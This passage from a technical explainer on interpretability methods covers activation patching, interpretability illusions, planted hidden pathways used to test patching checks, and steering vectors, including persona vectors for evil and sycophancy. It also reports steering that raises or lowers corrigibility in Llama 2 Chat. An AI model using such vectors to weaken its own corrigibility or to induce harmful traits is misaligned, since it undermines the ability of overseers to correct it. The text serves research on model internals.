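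Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, used two kinds of corrupted prompt to separate two steps in answering a multiple-choice question. A model has to work out which option is right, then give its letter. In their simplest task, the model reads that an object is white and has to choose its colour from four options, the first two being "(A) white" and "(B) grey".

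The researchers changed either the letters or the contents. For example, exchanging the first two letters gives "(B) white" followed by "(A) grey", and exchanging the contents gives "(A) grey" followed by "(B) white". The right answer changes from A to B in both cases, but "white" stays first in the list when the letters change and moves to second when the contents change.

They then took the activation at the end of each exchanged option in the clean run and inserted it at the end of an option in the corrupted run. They matched the options either by content, so that "white" went to "white", or by letter, so that A went to A. The table shows how much of the clean answer's logit this restored.

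| Model | What changed | Matched by content | Matched by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Letters | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Contents | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | Letters | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | Contents | 0.71 | 0.91 |

How the researchers matched the options made little difference when the letters changed. When the contents changed, matching by content worked much better in Llama, while matching by letter worked better in Qwen. Changing only the letters would not have revealed this difference between the models. The scores use the logit of a single answer rather than a logit difference, so they could include changes that affected all the letters equally.

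Wong and colleagues also patched only the part of the activation that a linear probe had used to tell right options from wrong ones. Matching by letter restored 0.75 to 0.87 of the logit in Llama and 0.38 to 0.45 in Qwen. Matching by content restored nothing, and in one case lowered the logit. So this small part of the activation seems tied to the letter, even though the full activation also carries a lot of information about the content.

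Another of their experiments shows why patching is needed as well as probing. Immediately after the last option, a probe could already identify the correct answer's position in the list. Patching the corresponding part of the activation there had almost no effect on the output, while the equivalent patch at the last token before the answer had a large effect. The early activation contained the information, but this patch provided no evidence that the model used it in that form to choose a letter.

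Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt when exploring, because they narrow down what each component responds to. To confirm a proposed circuit, a researcher should vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, corrupt all components outside it, and check that the model still answers correctly. Similar tests can help compare the whole circuits behind two tasks.

### Following "hot dog" through Phi-2

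The hot-dog readings suggested that Phi-2 recognises the food at "dog" and then passes that information to "was". Tuomi tested this by noising, with "The hot dog was" as the clean prompt and "The cold dog was" as the corrupted one. Each test replaced the residual stream at one position and layer of the hot run with its value from the cold run. The table shows the total probability of food words as the next token and how the model continued the sentence.

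| Position replaced | Layer | Probability of food words | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 | too spicy for the child |
| hot | 2 | 0.13 | too hot to eat, so |
| dog | 2 | 0.00 | panting heavily, so the |
| was | 2 | 0.16 | more expensive than the hamburger |
| dog | 8 | 0.02 | more appealing to the children |
| was | 12 | 0.06 | placed in the oven to cook |
| dog | 20 | 0.13 | too spicy for the little girl |
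| was | 20 | 0.00 | shivering in the cold weather |

Replacing "hot" at layer 2 makes little difference to the output. Replacing it with "cold" at the input would have the full effect, because that produces the cold prompt. Other positions must therefore have received the information by layer 2, which Tuomi attributes to attention in the first layer. The table covers this patch at only one layer, so it does not establish Tuomi's conclusion that patching "hot" never matters.

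At layer 2, replacing the activation at "dog" turns the sentence into one about an animal, but the same replacement has little effect by layer 20. At "was", the replacement has no effect at layer 2 and completely removes the food meaning at layer 20. We would expect this pattern if the model moves the information from "dog" to "was" between those layers.

The results fit less well with Tuomi's more specific claim that attention at layer 5, mainly through head 19, carries the information from "dog" to "was". Replacing "dog" at layer 8 can't affect anything that head 19 has already written to "was" at layer 5, yet it reduces the probability of food words from 0.16 to 0.02. Later layers must therefore still take information from "dog". These layers may normally carry most of the food meaning. Alternatively, head 19 may carry it as Tuomi proposes, and the later layers may then overwrite it with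 the animal meaning that the patch put at "dog". Replacing only head 19's output would help decide between these explanations.

The measure also makes some rows hard to interpret. After the replacement at "was" in layer 12, the probability of food words is only 0.06 because "placed" isn't a food word, but the continuation "placed in the oven to cook" is clearly about food. In another row, the probability of food words is 0.02, and the continuation "more appealing to the children" could describe either a food or an animal. Comparing the scores of food words with those of animal words would show more directly which meaning the model favours.

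These tests show that the activations at "dog" and "was" are necessary at certain layers. Tuomi's experiment with edibility and petness also tests "was" in the other direction. Adding the full difference vector to the cold run's activation gives exactly the hot run's activation, so this is the same as patching from hot to cold. It changed the prediction from animal to food, so the activation at "was" is also sufficient to produce the food meaning. Tuomi reports no such test for "dog".

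## Checking that a swap worked through the model's own mechanism

A patched run mixes activations from two prompts, so it can produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the model never uses on a real prompt. This can happen with a careful swap between matched prompts as well as with random noise.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a geometric example to show how swapping part of an activation can produce an unnatural one. Suppose each activation has two entries and natural activations always lie within a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the edge. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Swapping the whole vector avoids this, but the activations at the other positions still come from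 a different prompt.

### Harmless and harmful departures

Moving an activation outside its natural range is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers. For example, if the next step only adds two entries together, changing (2, 3) to (3, 2) leaves the sum at 5, even if the model never produces (3, 2) on its own. In general, if h is the activation, W is the next weight matrix, and v is a change for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh.

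A departure from natural activations is harmful if it activates a part of the network that is inactive in natural runs and that part produces the answer. Grant and colleagues show that adding a difference of means can do this. In their made-up circuit, the outputs of three units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. Each unit outputs zero when its input is negative. The two natural activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the two for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The mean for A minus the mean for B is d = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

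| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, plus d | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, plus d | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding d changes the answer from B to A in both cases. For the first B, the score comes entirely from unit 3, which never responds to a natural activation. For the second B, it comes from unit 1, which also responds to a natural A. A researcher who saw only the scores would count both swaps as successes.

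Grant and colleagues point out that moving the patched activation back to the region between the natural A activations removes the effect. For the first B, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0. But that point is the average of the two A activations, and the circuit doesn't recognise it as A. An activation can lie between natural ones without being natural itself, so this check can also reject a patch for the wrong reason.

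A harmful departure may not show up in the prompts the researcher tests. In an extended version of the circuit, a signal from the context can favour a third class, C. A signal of 0.8 is too weak to change the answer in a natural run, but after the patch on the first B it is enough to change the answer from A to C.

Whether a departure from the model's usual mechanism is harmful also depends on the researcher's claim. It may be acceptable if the claim is only that a direction can control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally works.

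### How far common interventions move activations

Grant and colleagues measured the departure for three methods:

- Mean-difference patching, which adds a difference of means to an activation, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- Replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them, in the same model.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS), in a 7-billion-parameter model. DAS trains a direction, or a set of directions, so that swapping activations along it changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. The model's own weights stay fixed.

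Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to turn it into the other. If the natural activations were 0 and 2 and the altered ones were 1 and 3, the distance would be 1. For all three methods, the distance between natural and altered activations was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. The measurement doesn't separate harmless departures from harmful ones, so they don't conclude that the methods are invalid.

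As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. Suppose a swap should make a sentence plural but keep it in the past tense. The penalty grows as the patched activation moves away, in distance or direction, from the average natural activation for plural sentences in the past tense. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. On synthetic data, a version that used only this penalty reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and gave directions that worked better on classes left out of training. But the penalty reduces all departures from natural activations alike, and Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway.

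### A direction that works only when swapped

Researchers often swap a single direction to find out where a model stores one feature. For a direction v of length one, the patch replaces h with

h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

where h′ is the activation from the other run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can succeed by combining two unrelated directions. One is disconnected: it differs between the runs but can't affect the output. The other is dormant: it could affect the output but has the same value in both runs.

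Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected and the second is dormant. The table shows the results of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| Direction swapped | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
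| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the patch splits the first unit's difference of 4 between two units. The second unit becomes 2, a value it never has in a natural run, and adds 4 to the output. The result looks as though the patch replaced x, but the third unit, which normally carries x, still has its old value.

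Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They trained a direction to carry the order of the two names, once in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the aim of the swap.

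| What they swapped | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, swapping the direction works, and so does swapping it without its disconnected part or swapping the whole activation. In the MLP, swapping the direction loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. If swapping one direction has a large effect and swapping the whole activation has none, the swap may not be working through the model's own mechanism, though two real effects could also be canceling each other.

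The shape of an MLP makes such directions easy to find. In GPT-2 Small, it turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the output. A feature in the residual stream influences the neurons partly along these dimensions. Such a direction can combine that part of the influence with another direction among the neurons that writes the feature back into the stream. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is little evidence of what the MLP learned. They expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. They recommend patching the stream itself, because all updates at a position pass through it.

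### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry will be common but object to calling it an illusion. They argue that removing the disconnected part can also make a good direction fail. In the copying network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part alone moves the output to 1.8 instead of 5, which is a fifth of the full change.

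The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, or two-fifths of the effect, so the test favours the wrong direction here. Scaling the remaining part back to length one restores the full effect for both directions, so the test still can't distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the labels are arbitrary in this network, since rotating the hidden units makes the misleading direction look like the real one. They argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, and would give a less natural account of the model.

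Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction made GPT-2 give the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as failing to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may simply produce one memorised answer.

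The two groups agree on much of the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, their trained direction changed about 4% of answers in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. The groups disagree about whether a partial effect in the MLP is misleading or reflects something real about the network. The experiments couldn't settle this because nobody knew the correct mechanism in advance.

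### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to existing models to create cases where the correct mechanism is known. They used GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". The other was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

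1. Choose a direction in the input to a later MLP layer, and find its highest value over all the test prompts.
2. Add a unit that responds only above that value. It stays at zero on every test prompt, so the model's answers don't change.
3. Connect the unit to the output, so that it can favour one answer when it does respond.
4. Run an intervention, then repeat it with the added units switched off. If the expected answer appears only when they are on, the intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

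Each modified model had 24 such units. In some versions the units wrote to the output directly, and in others they drove one or 64 existing neurons. In the hardest version, they drove 128 neurons but kept each within its normal range, so only the combination of values was unusual. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including whole-activation swaps, mean differences of various strengths, and directions trained with DAS.

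The obvious check is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the models that score chatbots' answers during training, does this with the Mahalanobis distance. This measure gives more weight to movement in directions where natural activations vary little. The library flags a patch as suspicious if the patched activation is far from natural ones and the patch has a large effect.

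Liu and Chen compared such distances with a test on the later layers:

1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, over natural runs that give the same answer as the patched run.
2. Repeat the patched run, but force every neuron to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the support for the answer disappears, as a share of the typical natural logit difference.

For example, if the typical logit difference is 3 and clamping the neurons lowers a patched run's difference from 4 to 1, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. Harmless departures score zero because they don't affect later neurons.

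They judged each test by its AUROC, another name for the AUC used earlier for probes. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine success. If two wrong-mechanism successes score 3 and 1, and two genuine ones score 2 and 0, the wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the test tends to score genuine successes higher. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the models, tasks and types of pathway.

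| Test | Pathway visible in single units | Every neuron in its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activity towards natural combinations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, the nearest-neighbour distance was below 0.5 for every model, and swaps that succeeded through the wrong mechanism usually produced activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can decide the answer through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. A normal-looking patched activation is therefore not evidence that the swap worked through the model's own mechanism.

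Clamping did much better when single units left their normal range, partly because of the test's design. A newly added unit has a natural range of zero, so clamping switches it off, which is almost the same operation used to define the correct label. In the fairer version of the test, where every neuron stays in range, simple clamping reached 0.94 for GPT-2 on agreement but no more than 0.70 anywhere else. Moving the activity towards natural combinations first usually helped in the larger models, but none of the tests worked reliably for Qwen on pronouns.

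Trained directions were especially likely to use a hidden pathway. On the pronoun task, when DAS trained on a model with visible pathways, those pathways supplied more than half of the support for the answer in 81–100% of its successes. On the agreement task, where the model's own signal was stronger, they supplied more than half in anywhere from under 1% to 76% of successes. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the main directions of variation and from the direction it had found in the unmodified model, it still succeeded on 8–26% of the pronoun examples, mostly through the planted pathways. A trained direction's success is therefore weak evidence that the swap worked through the model's own mechanism, unless the researcher also checks the later layers.

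In GPT-2, at least 98.5% of successful pronoun swaps relied mainly on visible pathways. A penalty for unusual activity in later layers reduced that share to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When DAS was barred from the main directions, however, almost all of its remaining successes still used the hidden pathways.

### What happens in unmodified models

These experiments show what can go wrong when a hidden pathway exists, but not how often models have one. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the original models, and added the indirect-object task for three of them. For whole-activation swaps, mean differences and ordinary trained directions, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1 in any model and task. Even when they prevented DAS from using the main direction of variation in Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1.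 DAS had probably found more of the model's own signal, which extends beyond one direction.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with 49 of 154 successes on agreement scoring above 1 under the same restriction, all of them at the last token. Whole-activation swaps at that position produced no such cases. Liu and Chen call the 49 cases candidates, since clamping can overestimate a neuron's importance when later layers react to the clamping.

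On the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single units left their range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within it. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention. The low rates suggest that the most visible kind of failure is uncommon in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

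They don't settle the dispute about MLP layers either, because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect the fewest misleading directions.

### Interactions and the case for close pairs

Even if a swap activates no hidden pathway, its effect can depend on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed that the effect of noising a component equals the effect of denoising it plus an interaction:

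interaction = clean − restored − damaged + corrupted

Each term is an output such as a logit difference. "Restored" is the corrupted run with the component set to its clean value, and "damaged" is the clean run with the component set to its corrupted value. This is the same four-condition calculation used earlier for "hot" and "dog", with the component as one factor and everything that bypasses it as the other. Suppose the output is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the restored run, 0 in the damaged run and −2 in the corrupted run. Denoising raises the output by 1 (from −2 to −1), noising lowers it by 4 (from 4 to 0), and the interaction is the difference between these effects, 3.

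The interaction can't exceed the product of how far the component's output moves between the two runs, how far everything else moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. If the later computation is linear, the interaction is zero no matter how far either moves.

The simplest curved case is an output equal to m × b, where m comes from the component and b from the rest of the model. If both rise from 1 to 2, restoring m alone adds 1 to the output, and the interaction is also 1. If both rise only to 1.5, restoring m alone adds 0.5 and the interaction is 0.25. Halving both increases therefore halves the component's own effect but divides the interaction by four.

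Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. They ranked all the attention heads by noising and again by denoising. When the prompts differed in one singular or plural word, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.996). On the indirect-object task, the correlation was 0.919 when the two names traded places, but 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used names that didn't repeat. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation for these more distant prompts was only 0.15.

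With the distant prompts, one name mover in GPT-2 Small had the largest denoising effect of any head, 2.58. Its interaction was −2.28, so its noising effect was only 0.29, which ranked twelfth.

Groups of components interact too. With the same distant prompts, corrupting the 26 heads of the known indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference in favor of the right answer while the circuit was intact, but lowered it once the circuit was corrupted. You can't predict this reversal by adding up the effects of single heads.

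These results favour close pairs, but a pair that is too close can hide components relevant to the question. When the two names are swapped, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so heads that detect the repetition behave much the same in both runs. Noising with that pair would leave all four known induction heads out of the top 26, whereas noising with the more distant prompts ranks one of them second.

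A sensible first step is to take the closest pair of prompts that differ in the feature under study and patch in both directions. The two patched runs and the clean and corrupted runs provide the four numbers needed to calculate the interaction. If the model performs the step of interest on both prompts, the researcher also needs a more distant pair in which only one prompt requires that step, and should report the interaction alongside the effect.

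## Building a steering vector from two conditions

Unlike patching, steering can be used on prompts that belong to neither condition. For example, a researcher can average the difference in activations between flattering and frank answers, add it to the model's activations while it answers an unrelated question, and see whether the reply becomes more flattering.

### The recipe

1. Collect pairs of texts. In each pair, the positive example shows the target behaviour and the negative example shows its opposite or its absence.
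2. Run the model on every text and save the residual stream at one layer and position.
3. Subtract the negative activation from the positive one in each pair, and average the differences.
4. Choose a strength by trying several values on new prompts.
5. Add the vector, multiplied by that strength, to the residual stream at the same layer while the model generates text.

With n pairs, the vector and the intervention are

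v = (1/n) × Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

h → h + αv

where h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are the positive and negative activations of pair i. A negative α steers away from the behaviour.

In this made-up example, a model answers questions with two options, A and B. The first entry of each activation tracks how flattering the answer is. The second is positive when the answer is A and negative when it is B.

| Pair | Letter of the flattering answer | h⁺ | h⁻ | Difference |
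|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (6, 1) | (1, −1) | (5, 2) |
| 2 | B | (7, −1) | (2, 1) | (5, −2) |
| 3 | B | (4, −1) | (1, 1) | (3, −2) |
| 4 | A | (5, 1) | (2, −1) | (3, 2) |

The average difference is v = (4, 0). The effect of the answer's letter cancels out because the flattering answer is A in two pairs and B in the other two. Steering a new activation of (2, 1) with α = 0.5 gives (4, 1).

### Three constructions

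Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built a steering vector from a single pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Their method, Activation Addition, pads the shorter prompt to the same number of tokens, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's token by token, and adds the difference to the activations of a new prompt. Without steering, their model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love vector, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

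Subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings" gives another steering vector. Adding it at the best layer of GPT-2 XL made more than 90% of continuations mention weddings, compared with about 2% normally. Steering had a smaller effect on toxicity. In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, it lowered the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 and made the text less fluent.

A steering vector built from a single pair of prompts includes all the accidental differences between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over many pairs, hundreds for some behaviours. Both prompts in a pair contained the same two-option question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the alternative. They computed the difference between the activations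 at these two letters, averaged it across pairs, and added the result to the model's activations at every token after the user's prompt.

In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, they measured the average probability of the answer that showed the behaviour. For corrigibility, which means accepting correction or change by people, this probability was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, it fell from 0.63 to 0.60 with the vector added, so steering failed on that test. They limited the steering strength α because larger values made free-form answers worse. The best layers were near the middle of the network.

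Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, use principal component analysis (PCA) instead of the average. PCA finds the first principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Zou and colleagues apply it to the differences within pairs, typically with 5 to 128 examples, and use the resulting direction both to read activations and to change them.

| Construction | What it computes | Where it reads |
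|---|---|---|
| Activation Addition | One difference | Every token of two short prompts |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | The mean of many differences | The answer letter |
| Representation engineering | The first principal component of many differences | The last token of a prompt about a concept, or each token of a response |

### When the mean and the principal component disagree

The mean captures what the differences have in common, but standard PCA subtracts the mean first and then finds the direction in which the differences vary most. In the example, subtracting (4, 0) from the four differences leaves (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, −2) and (−1, 2). The squares of the first entries add up to 4 and those of the second entries to 16. The first principal component is therefore (0, 1), the direction of the answer letter. It is perpendicular to the mean, and adding it would not make the answers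 more flattering.

A principal component also has no sign, since (0, 1) and (0, −1) describe the same line. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, reverses the component if the negative examples score higher along it than the positive ones. In this example both groups average zero along the component, so this check doesn't determine the sign.

Zou and colleagues avoid the problem for behaviours by reversing every other difference before applying PCA. The four differences become (5, 2), (−5, 2), (3, −2) and (−3, −2), which average zero. The squares now add up to 68 for flattery and 16 for the letter, so the component is (1, 0), the same direction as the mean. Zou and colleagues also scale each difference to length one, which doesn't change the result here. One option in *EasySteer* subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its activations, which has the same effect as the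 reversal.

Reversing signs works only if the behaviour outweighs everything else that varies. If the letter entries were 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, the squares would add up to 68 for flattery and 144 for the letter, so PCA would pick out the letter again. The mean would still be (4, 0).

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the mean difference is the single vector v that minimizes the average squared distance between h⁻ + v and h⁺. In the example, this average is 5 for v = (4, 0) and 6 for v = (4, 1). The theorem is about distances between activations, so it doesn't guarantee that adding the mean difference changes the model's output the most.

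Im and Li also compared the two methods on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The mean gave the target answer a higher probability for every behaviour, by 7 to 29 percentage points. But the comparison may be unfair to the original method. It used questions with answer letters, and Panickssery and colleagues had found that activations for such questions always separate by letter. Im and Li's formula for representation engineering also doesn't reverse any signs.

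*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite ranking for free-form text. On ordinary contrasts, the principal component succeeded more often than the mean in all three models tested (0.77 against 0.60 in Gemma 2 9B, for example). This is possibly because the strength of the behaviour varied more from pair to pair than anything else did, which would make the behaviour itself the direction of greatest variation.

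### Which tokens to read

Ye and colleagues mainly studied where the activations should come from. They tried to steer three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters toward 20 behaviours, such as mentioning coffee, using many emojis or refusing requests. They counted a steered answer as a success if another model judged that it showed the behaviour and was still readable.

| Text the model read | Last token | Average over all tokens |
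|---|---|---|
| A prompt asking for the behaviour | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| The prompt and an answer showing the behaviour | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| The answer alone | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The best vectors came from the last token of the prompt, before the behaviour had appeared. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering depends more on what the model is about to do than on what the text already contains. They checked this with tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, which are complete once the answer appears. Vectors read just before the answer steered much better than vectors averaged over text that included the answer.

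They also propose a contrast between more closely matched prompts. To make a model mention dogs, they give it an instruction, three examples and an unfinished line such as "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They save the activation at the last token, then subtract the activation for the same final question and unfinished line without the instruction or examples. Compared with an ordinary contrast, this raised the success rate of the mean from 0.60 to 0.86 in Gemma, from 0.35 to 0.55 in Llama and from 0.58 to 0.73 in Qwen. The gain is consistent with the earlier rule about reading both runs at the same token. These rates are the best across many layers and strengths, so a researcher who chose both in advance would probably see lower ones.

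### Persona vectors

In 2025 Anthropic published persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues developed for character traits such as evil and sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method and use it as follows:

1. Write instructions that bring out the trait and instructions that suppress it. They used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, which gave 100 answers per trait.
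2. Let the model answer under each kind of instruction.
3. Ask another model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and discard answers that score too low on either.
4. Average the residual stream over the tokens of each remaining answer, average over answers, and subtract one group's mean from the other's.

The third step matters because a model may ignore its instructions. Without it, the "evil" group could contain many harmless answers.

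*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses persona vectors to monitor and change a model's traits in economic games. To monitor a trait, the researchers average the activations over a response and take the dot product of that average with the trait's vector. With v = (4, 0), a response that averages (3, 1) scores 12 and one that averages (1, 1) scores 4. To change the trait, they add a multiple of the vector to the model's activations, then record choices such as how much money the model shares.

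Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model. Because activations grow during training, the researchers set the steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation length. For example, if the typical length is 50, a strength of 0.2 adds a vector of length 10.

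In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it. They called a trait steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. They called it intractable if it started low and barely changed, or if they couldn't build a usable vector.

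| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 5 |

A small steering effect may therefore just mean that the model already shows the trait. The table has no "evil" result for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the positive examples. A vector from a further-trained copy of the model did bring out the trait in the original, so failing to build a vector doesn't show that a model has no direction for the trait. gpt-oss-20b also assigned the scores, which followed similar trends to GPT-4.1-mini's on the three traits that Zeng, Emami and Choi checked.

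### What steering shows about a model's internals

If adding v produces a behaviour, v is sufficient to shift the model towards that behaviour at that strength and on those prompts. The model may still not use v when it behaves that way without v being added, as in the earlier made-up circuit with a normally inactive unit.

Two different vectors can also steer the same trait. The earliest persona vectors in OLMo had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Adding an early vector of length 10 therefore moves the activation about 3 along the later direction and about 9.5 at right angles to it. If the finished model uses the later direction, most of the early vector is irrelevant to the trait, yet it still steers. Zeng, Emami and Choi cite a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) that steering vectors are not identifiable, which usually means that the evidence cannot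 single out one correct answer.

Zou and colleagues describe two tests that go further than steering. To find out whether the direction is necessary, a researcher removes it and checks whether the model gets worse at the behaviour:

h → h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

Removing the component of h = (5, 1) along v = (4, 0) leaves (0, 1). In a stricter test of sufficiency, the researcher removes everything related to the concept, restores only the chosen direction, and checks whether the behaviour returns. Most of the steering results above come from adding a vector to an intact model, so they are evidence that the vector has a causal effect, but not that it is necessary for the behaviour.

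### Measuring steerability

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, introduced a measure of how well a vector works. For questions with two possible answers, let m(α) be the logit difference in favour of the answer that shows the behaviour, at strength α. They measure m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line. Steerability is its slope:

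s = Σ (α_k − ᾱ)(m_k − m̄) / Σ (α_k − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ and m̄ are the averages of the strengths and of the logit differences. Suppose that m is −1.0, 0.5 and 2.2 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1. The slope is (2.2 + 1.0)/2 = 1.6, so each unit of strength adds about 1.6 to the logit difference. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which can hide failures. If one question has a slope of 3 and another has a slope of −1, the average is 1 even though steering backfires on the second question. Tan and colleagues measured each question separately in 40 datasets, using Contrastive Activation Addition on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation depended on whether the target answer was A or B, or "Yes" or "No", even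 though the training pairs were balanced in both respects.

The datasets that steered well in one model tended to steer well in the other (rank correlation 0.77). This suggests that success depends more on the behaviour and the pairs than on the model, though two models are a small sample. Steerability on the original prompts also predicted steerability on prompts with added instructions for or against the behaviour (rank correlation 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen). On average, the vectors worked less well on the changed prompts.

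### Which properties of the pairs predict success

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, posted in February 2026, Braun (2025) found two properties of the training activations that predicted more reliable steering. Braun used 36 datasets of the same kind in Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 pairs for each vector and 500 new questions for each test.

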